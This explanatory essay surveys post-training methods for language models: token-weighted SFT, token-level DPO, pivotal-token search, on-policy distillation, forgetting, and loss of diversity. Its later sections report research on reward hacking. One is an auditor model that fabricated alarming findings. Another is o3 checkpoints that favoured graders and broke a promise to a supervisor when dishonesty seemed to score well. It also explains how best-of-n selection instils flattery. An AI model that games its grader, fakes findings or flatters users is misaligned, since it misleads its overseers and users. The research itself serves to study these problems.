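The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop gradient") means that training treats the multiplier as a constant. In code, this changes one line.

A token's logit is the raw score that the model converts into the token's probability, $p$. SFT raises the logit of the example's token in proportion to $1-p$, and DFT raises it in proportion to $p(1-p)$.

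| Token's probability | Push from SFT | Push from DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Wu and colleagues call the SFT gradients for unlikely tokens excessively large. They are large compared with those of reinforcement learning, but the gradient with respect to the logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude. The more important difference is that SFT learns most from unlikely tokens, while DFT nearly ignores them and learns most from tokens to which the model assigns a probability near one half.

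DFT, which gives less weight to tokens the model finds unlikely, improved maths accuracy more than SFT did. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked solutions and averaged its accuracy over five maths benchmarks. SFT raised the average from 15.9% to 18.0%, and DFT raised it to 31.6%. DFT also beat SFT on the four other models they tried, by between 1 and 14 points. Weighting each example by the probability of the whole answer, instead of token by token, gave no gain over the base model.

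They then had the same 1.5-billion-parameter model write four solutions to each of 100,000 problems and kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones. Plain SFT on these reached 24.0%, DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions 23.2%, online training with GRPO 32.0%, and DFT 35.4%. In this experiment, a filtered dataset with a better SFT loss beat online reinforcement learning. But they tested only one small model on one kind of task, and other GRPO settings might have done better.

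DFT fails when the model has to learn something new. On factual questions from Google users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. The model assigns low probability to the tokens of a new fact, and DFT gives such tokens almost no weight. Token cleaning may keep them, because their probability can rise a lot after a little training.

DFT also feeds on itself, since a token that gains probability gains weight. Zhu and colleagues found that this made the model drift far from where it started on medical data. Their anchored version adds a penalty for the drift:

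$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta]\big]$$

The penalty compares the two models' next-token probabilities, and $\lambda$ is only 0.05. With 10,000 medical examples, Llama-2-7B's average rose from 31.4% to 33.4% with SFT and 42.0% with the anchored loss, but fell to 29.2% with DFT. Adding the same kind of penalty to plain SFT didn't help. On maths, where DFT already worked, the anchor added about a point at that size.

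All of these methods leave the curated dataset as it is and need no new judgements, so a developer can add them to an existing SFT pipeline with little extra work. The evidence so far covers maths, code and knowledge, and there is little evidence on whether token weights would improve chat or safety.

### Putting preferences on tokens

A preference loss can also work at a finer scale. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, saw that DPO makes a model drift from its reference much faster on rejected answers than on preferred ones. They measure the drift at every token of an answer $y$,

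$$K(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

and add the difference to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(g_w-g_l)-\alpha\beta\,(K(y_l)-K(y_w))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and the better of the two versions treats $K(y_w)$ as a constant during training. The loss can then fall only if the model separates the two answers without drifting too far on the rejected one. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 59.4% for DPO, and the answers were more varied.

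The labels still cover whole answers, however, so nothing in this loss identifies the first "25" as the mistake in the train example. Several methods from 2026 try to infer which tokens matter from ordinary pairs. GAW-PO reduces the weight of a rejected token when pushing it down would interfere with the preferred behaviour, which should help when the two answers share a lot of text. *Se-DPO* (2026) varies the KL penalty by token and updates it during training, because the tokens that carry the preference change as the model learns. In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) model each next token as a separate comparison, and report better and more varied answers than with DPO or earlier token-level losses.

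Token-level feedback inferred from preference pairs may miss a mistake late in an answer. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found that a DPO-trained model differs from its reference model mostly in the first tokens of an answer.

Microsoft measured the effect of single tokens directly when it trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search for "pivotal tokens", which sharply change the chance that a solution will succeed:

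1. Take a problem with a checkable answer that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, and one full solution to it.
2. Estimate the chance of success before and after a stretch of the solution, by sampling many continuations from each point and checking their answers.
3. If the chance changes enough, split the stretch in two and repeat, until the change is small or only one token is left.
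4. Turn each pivotal token into a DPO pair. The prompt is the problem plus the solution so far, the preferred answer is a single token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected answer is a single token that lowers it.

In the train example, the prompt would end at "which is 12:", with "15" preferred and "25" rejected. The rejected response then contains no correct steps for DPO to make less likely.

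Pivotal tokens often aren't mistakes. In one of Microsoft's examples, a model can either cross-multiply or multiply both sides by each denominator. Both methods are valid, but the model succeeds more often when it cross-multiplies. In another example, a solution that could have served as a preferred answer contained a token that had a probability of 0.12 and made a correct result less likely. Ordinary DPO would have reinforced that token strongly because it was so unlikely.

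| Test | SFT | Pivotal-token DPO | Judge-labelled DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

Token pairs helped more with maths, and whole-answer pairs labelled by GPT-4o helped more with chat. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token-level feedback, because the two datasets also had different prompts and sources of answers, and the GPT-4o-labelled one was more than three times as large. The search for token pairs also takes many samples for every token it examines and works only where a program can check the result. Curation still matters, because somebody has to find problems of the right difficulty.

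### Letting a teacher score every token

On-policy distillation gets a score for every token much more cheaply. The student writes an answer, and a teacher model reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, gives the algorithm in four steps:

1. Choose the teacher and load it alongside the student.
2. Sample answers from the student, and record the probability it gave each token.
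3. Run the teacher once over the same text to get its probabilities, and give each token the reward $r_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$.
4. Update the student with an ordinary reinforcement learning step, using $r_t$ as the token's reward. Then go back to step 2 with the updated student.

The loss that this reduces is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big]\right]$$

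This is called the reverse KL divergence because SFT on a teacher's answers minimises the same quantity with the two models swapped. SFT makes the student cover everything the teacher might write. The reverse version penalises the student for writing anything the teacher wouldn't, so the student can settle on one of several good ways to answer.

A reward on the sampled token is enough to reduce the whole divergence. At one position, with $v$ standing for a possible next token, *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) derives

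$$\nabla\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T]=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(v)\right]$$

The product rule gives a second term, which is zero because the student's probabilities sum to one. The log-ratio in the brackets is $-r_t$, so using $r_t$ as the reward for each sampled token lowers the divergence on average.

The table applies this to the two places in the train example where the student writes "25". It assumes that the student considers only "25" and "15".

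| Position | Token | Student | Teacher | Reward if written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "which is 12:" | 25 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 |
| "which is 12:" | 15 | 0.40 | 0.98 | +0.90 |
| "arrives at 12:" | 25 | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| "arrives at 12:" | 15 | 0.03 | 0.05 | +0.51 |

The divergence is $0.6\times3.40-0.4\times0.90=1.68$ at the first position and about 0.005 at the second, so the first "25" gets a heavy penalty and the second gets almost none. The second penalty is small because, given the student's preceding text, the teacher would also be likely to write 12:25. Thinking Machines Lab shows the same pattern in a real answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The words that began each wrong line of reasoning got the largest penalties, and the wrong final answer got almost none.

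### How much compute it saves

Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers by a strong reasoning model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. By extrapolation, fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. Distillation used about a ninth of the compute that this fine-tuning would have needed if the answers already existed, and about a thirtieth if a teacher model had to generate them. Alibaba's Qwen team had earlier reported 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation, both starting from a model that scored 55%.

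In a more controlled comparison, the lab trained a base model with reinforcement learning, then distilled the trained model back into the original base model. The student matched its teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer steps, with roughly 50 to 100 times less compute. Reinforcement learning gives one score per answer, while the teacher gives one per token. But the teacher first had to be trained with reinforcement learning, so the saving applies only to copying a skill that a model has already learned.

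Distillation can also repair damage from other training. The lab wanted an assistant that knew the lab's internal documents, and measured both how well the assistant knew them and how well it followed instructions.

| Model | Company knowledge | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After 70% documents, 30% chats | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

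The teacher in the last row was the original Qwen3-8B, and the prompts were general ones from Tülu 3. The student recovered most of its assistant behaviour and kept its new knowledge. SFT couldn't do this. Qwen3-32B's IFEval score fell even when the lab fine-tuned the model on its own unedited answers, probably because each batch differs a little from the model's true distribution and the errors build up.

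A developer who uses documents to teach a model principles might want the same repair. It carries a risk, though, because the older model's answers also reflect its older values.

### When a better teacher doesn't help

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) showed that distillation can erase what a student gained from reinforcement learning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning lost all its gains when they distilled it from its own earlier version. Distilling it from a 7-billion-parameter teacher in the same family reduced it to the same level, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student.

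The 7-billion model also failed as a teacher for the original 1.5-billion model, while training with the small model's own improved version as the teacher closed more than 80% of the gap between them. Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher has to reason in a similar way to the student and know something the student's training didn't include. The failing teacher still gave correct answers higher average scores than wrong ones, about as reliably as the successful teacher did. Li and colleagues suspect that its token scores pulled in conflicting directions and cancelled out, but they haven't tested this.

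Curated data can fix part of the problem. When Li and colleagues first fine-tuned a student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers, distillation worked much better than when it started from the base model, and the advantage lasted. This makes sense because the teacher can score only what the student writes, while SFT can introduce good steps that the student would never have produced. Prompts from the teacher's own training also gave better results, but they made the student's answers less varied, so Li and colleagues suggest mixing in other prompts.

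Long answers are a more serious problem, because the teacher's scores get less reliable as the student's text moves away from anything the teacher would have written. When Li and colleagues let the teacher take over from the student after 1,000 tokens, accuracy rose by 37 points, but when it took over after 16,000 tokens, accuracy rose by only 2. Training worked best with answers of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 or more. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found that performance on long reasoning got worse across five reasoning models when each model acted as its own teacher after seeing the solution. This is a concern for agents, whose tasks can run much longer than a maths solution.

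### Online training without preference judgements

On-policy distillation is online, because the student keeps generating new answers as it changes, but it doesn't require anyone to judge which of two answers is better. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) states formally that the student determines where the scoring happens and the teacher supplies the target probabilities. The loss is the RLHF objective with the reward removed and the teacher in place of the reference model. Thinking Machines Lab implemented it this way, by swapping the model in the KL penalty of its reinforcement learning code.

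The method therefore meets the weak sense of "alone", but whether a pipeline meets the strong sense depends on the teacher. Every token score from a preference-trained teacher reflects its learned preferences and its faults. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a student that picked up its teacher's shorter reasoning without any reward for brevity.

Written principles can supply the judgement instead. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), the teacher is a model with a safety policy in its prompt, and the student learns to match it without seeing the policy. Sun and colleagues used the same hidden-instruction technique, but in *PolicyAlign* the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them. The developers still curate the data, but only by filtering the prompts. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) adds SFT for the teacher, on a mixture of safety rewrites and the base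 model's ordinary answers, to make it safer without making it curt or overcautious. A base model with principles in its prompt could in theory be the teacher and meet the strong sense, if its token probabilities were good enough to learn from.

The best direct evidence on safety comes from *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), which used a teacher whose developers had built safety into its pretraining. In on-policy distillation, the student learns from the teacher's scores on text the student wrote. A student the same size as the teacher (1.7 billion parameters) resisted attacks better after this method than after training on the teacher's answers, and stayed about as useful. Training on the teacher's answers sometimes left the student less robust than ordinary safety post-training did.

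*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes recipes with many specialist teachers, in which a developer sends each prompt to the teacher for its subject. The developer curates the data by choosing the prompts and deciding which teacher scores each one, while the token scores determine what the student learns from its answers. The student needs no preference loss at this stage, but the specialists have usually been trained with reinforcement learning.

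## What side effects does each route have?

Post-training can achieve the developer's goal and still cause damage that nobody was measuring. The model may lose old skills, give a narrower range of answers, or learn to give answers that score well without being better.

### Forgetting old skills

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use. For each task, they used the same prompts for SFT and GRPO, which had a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. They tested the models on unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and IFEval. Because settings such as the learning rate affect how much a model forgets, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach.

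With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the model improved at the new task. SFT could reach similar scores on the new task, but scores on the old benchmarks fell much more. The trade-off was worst for maths, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop on the old benchmarks.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model had moved on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big]\Big]$$

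Here $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning and $x$ is a prompt from the new task, so a developer can estimate the damage without listing every old skill that might be at risk. Shenfeld and colleagues tested many predictors of forgetting on a tiny image network that had to learn to label handwritten digits as odd or even while still recognising clothes. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the network's weights had changed accounted for 34% to 58%. For the language models, the distance accounted for 71%.

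The digit task also shows why reinforcement learning changes the model less than SFT does. Any even digit is a correct answer for an even image. Suppose that, shown a 4, the network answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with 0.199, "0" with 0.001 and "9" with 0.2. Reinforcement learning can make it fully correct by removing "9" and scaling up the rest, which is a KL distance of 0.22 from the original model, measured as in the RLHF penalty. SFT can also make it fully correct, but if the data happens to label every even image "0", the network has to learn to always give an answer it almost never gave, and the distance is 6.9. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward ends at the correct solution closest to the original model.

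They then separated two possible causes, fresh answers and wrong answers, by comparing four methods on the science questions.

| What the model learns from | Answers from a fixed outside source | Fresh answers from the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | SFT: forgets more | SFT on its own correct answers: forgets less |
| Right and wrong answers | SimPO: forgets more | GRPO: forgets less |

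A preference loss gives no protection when the model trains on fixed data written by somebody else, while SFT does little harm if the model keeps writing its own examples. In the digit task, SFT did even better than reinforcement learning when Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels were closest to the original network's outputs and trained on those. SFT on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

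This result is encouraging for curated data but hard to apply, because nobody can calculate the closest good answers for open-ended chat. Having the model write its own examples is a reasonable substitute, though Thinking Machines Lab found that even SFT on a model's own unedited answers could damage its instruction-following. The experiments behind this result also used fairly small models, and nobody yet knows why moving further on a new task disrupts old skills.

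### Does SFT only memorise?

Apart from whether training makes a model forget earlier abilities, researchers dispute whether the model can apply what it has just learned to a new version of the task. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on an arithmetic card game and on finding a route through city streets. It then tested the models under changed rules. In the card game, for example, a jack, queen or king might count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 or 13 in the test. The tests also changed the images the models were shown.

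Models trained with reinforcement learning coped with both kinds of change, while SFT models tended to keep applying the rules from training. But the reinforcement learning runs started from a model already trained with SFT, because without SFT the model's output format was too unstable for reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore supports using reinforcement learning after SFT rather than in place of it.

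The title also overstates the evidence. If every prompt in an SFT dataset states the same rule, a model can fit the data without using the rule's text. Lin, Sang and colleagues made this objection in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), using the same card game and a box-pushing puzzle. When they varied the instructions in the training prompts, SFT models learned to follow new ones. Adding written reasoning to the examples helped with harder versions of the puzzles, and models trained with both changes matched or beat the reinforcement learning baselines.

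Filtering the SFT data may also help. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes this as a way to close the gap in models that handle both images and text. It could work because GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, and so learns nothing from prompts on which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Ordinary SFT trains on all of them unless a developer removes some first.

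The same probably applies to alignment data, since Kutasov and colleagues found that training on advice about varied dilemmas generalised much better than training on test-like scenarios. The failures seen after SFT on narrow data come mostly from the data rather than from SFT itself.

### Losing variety

An assistant asked for a poem many times will often write nearly the same one, while a base model will write many different poems. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured this in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) by scoring how much poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 differed in meaning at each stage of training. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. SFT therefore caused the larger absolute drop, and DPO roughly halved the remaining diversity.

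The final model can still produce some of the lost variety. When the researchers asked it for several poems at once, with a probability for each, the poems scored about two-thirds as high for variety as the base model's.

They trace part of the loss to the people who judge the answers, who tend to prefer familiar-sounding text even when it is no better. Suppose the reward is an answer's real quality $q$ plus a bonus for familiarity, $a\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The best model under the RLHF objective is then

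$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+a/\beta}\;e^{\,q(x,y)/\beta}$$

A slight preference for familiar answers, repeated over many judgements, makes the common answer dominate. For example, if two opening lines are equally good and the reference model uses them 60% and 40% of the time, then with $a=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 6 and the split becomes 92% to 8%.

Using the same scores to select data can be worse. For example, a model might tell two equally funny jokes equally often, while a reward model happens to score one of them 0.1 points higher.

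| Method | Joke A | Joke B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 50% |
| SFT on jokes that pass a filter | 50% | 50% |
| KL-regularised optimum, $\beta=0.1$ | 73% | 27% |
| SFT on best-of-8 winners | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Suppose a model answers a prompt with either joke A or joke B, both acceptable, and a scorer rates A even slightly higher. Best-of-8 keeps only the highest-scoring of eight samples, so it keeps joke B only when all eight are joke B. A pass/fail filter keeps both jokes in their original proportions, and so, in theory, does reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward. For creative work, a developer may do better to keep several acceptable answers to each prompt than to keep only the highest-scoring one. That won't help much if the teacher model's own range is narrow, since a student trained on its answers learns that range.

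### Exploiting the score

A reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and hard optimisation finds the imperfections. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, the large model's score followed

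$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. If $a=1$ and $b=0.25$ for best-of-n, quality peaks at $d=2$, a KL distance of 4. That takes about 150 samples per prompt, and drawing more makes the answers worse.

Models can still learn to exploit better judges. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When a judge scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Having the judge compare two investigations of the same target was more robust, but the researchers also had to include harmless targets to keep false alarms rare.

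A model that behaves well only because it expects good behaviour to score well is much harder to spot than an auditor that fakes its findings, because the faking leaves evidence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that changes what a model believes about its grader, the process that scores its answers.

They train two copies of a model on synthetic documents. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) and the model's developer prefers ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the feature $f$, here list comprehensions:

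$$\text{grader gap}=\mathrm{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

$G$ and $D$ stand for what the grader and the developer prefer. If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Teaching only one belief wouldn't be enough, because a model might write more comprehensions just from having read about them. Stating the preferences in a prompt doesn't work reliably either, because capable models often suspect a test.

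The researchers applied this to checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, changed comparatively little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also includes an honesty test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

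| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Of the four checkpoints, the late one was the most honest when it expected honesty to score well and the most dishonest when it did not. A developer who tested it only in the first case would have been reassured, even though its honesty depended on that expectation.

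The trend varied between tests, and these checkpoints weren't the released o3. It may not hold for other models, either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Olmo's run was probably much smaller than OpenAI's and followed both SFT and DPO.

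### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Varied prompts help SFT to generalise, but in reinforcement learning variety may also favour a habit of working out what the grader wants. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training strengthens a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected. If 10,000 successful attempts are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets reinforced about 1,000 times. With 1,000 kinds of task, the trick gets reinforced about 10 times, but the habit of working out what the grader wants could still be reinforced on all 10,000 attempts.

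*Physics of RL* gives a toy mathematical model of this argument. In the model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start, though the rarer it is, the more variety is needed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training. Such measurements could test the argument about variety.

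Doing what the user wants works across many kinds of task, just as reward-seeking does, and it earns the same reward wherever the grader is accurate. By this argument, training might favour a general strategy over narrow tricks, but which general strategy wins probably depends on how often the grader is wrong and on what the model was inclined to do beforehand. Good SFT data might help by shaping that inclination, though nobody has shown that it prevents reward-seeking in a long training run.

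### Does a fixed dataset avoid the problem?

SFT on a fixed dataset doesn't reward the model for tricks that would score well, because nothing scores its answers during training. But if a reward model chose the examples, the dataset already reflects that reward model's mistakes.

Suppose 5% of a model's answers open with flattery, and the reward model overrates flattery so much that a flattering answer always scores highest. Best-of-8 selection then picks a flattering answer whenever at least one of the eight samples contains flattery, which happens $1-0.95^8$, or 34%, of the time. A model that copies this dataset perfectly will flatter users in about a third of its answers. If the developer samples from the new model and selects again, flattering answers will make up 96% of the selected data. A single round of selection limits the damage, but repeated rounds bring back most of the optimisation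 pressure of reinforcement learning, even with a plain SFT loss.

SFT can also directly teach a model to defer to a grader. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues used SFT to train three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please either users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided most strongly with the authority it was trained to please. The datasets were designed to have this effect, so the result doesn't show that ordinary curated data would do the same. Still, a teacher trained heavily with reinforcement learning can pass on habits it learned from its own rewards. A developer could use the same test to compare a student's grader gap with its teacher's.
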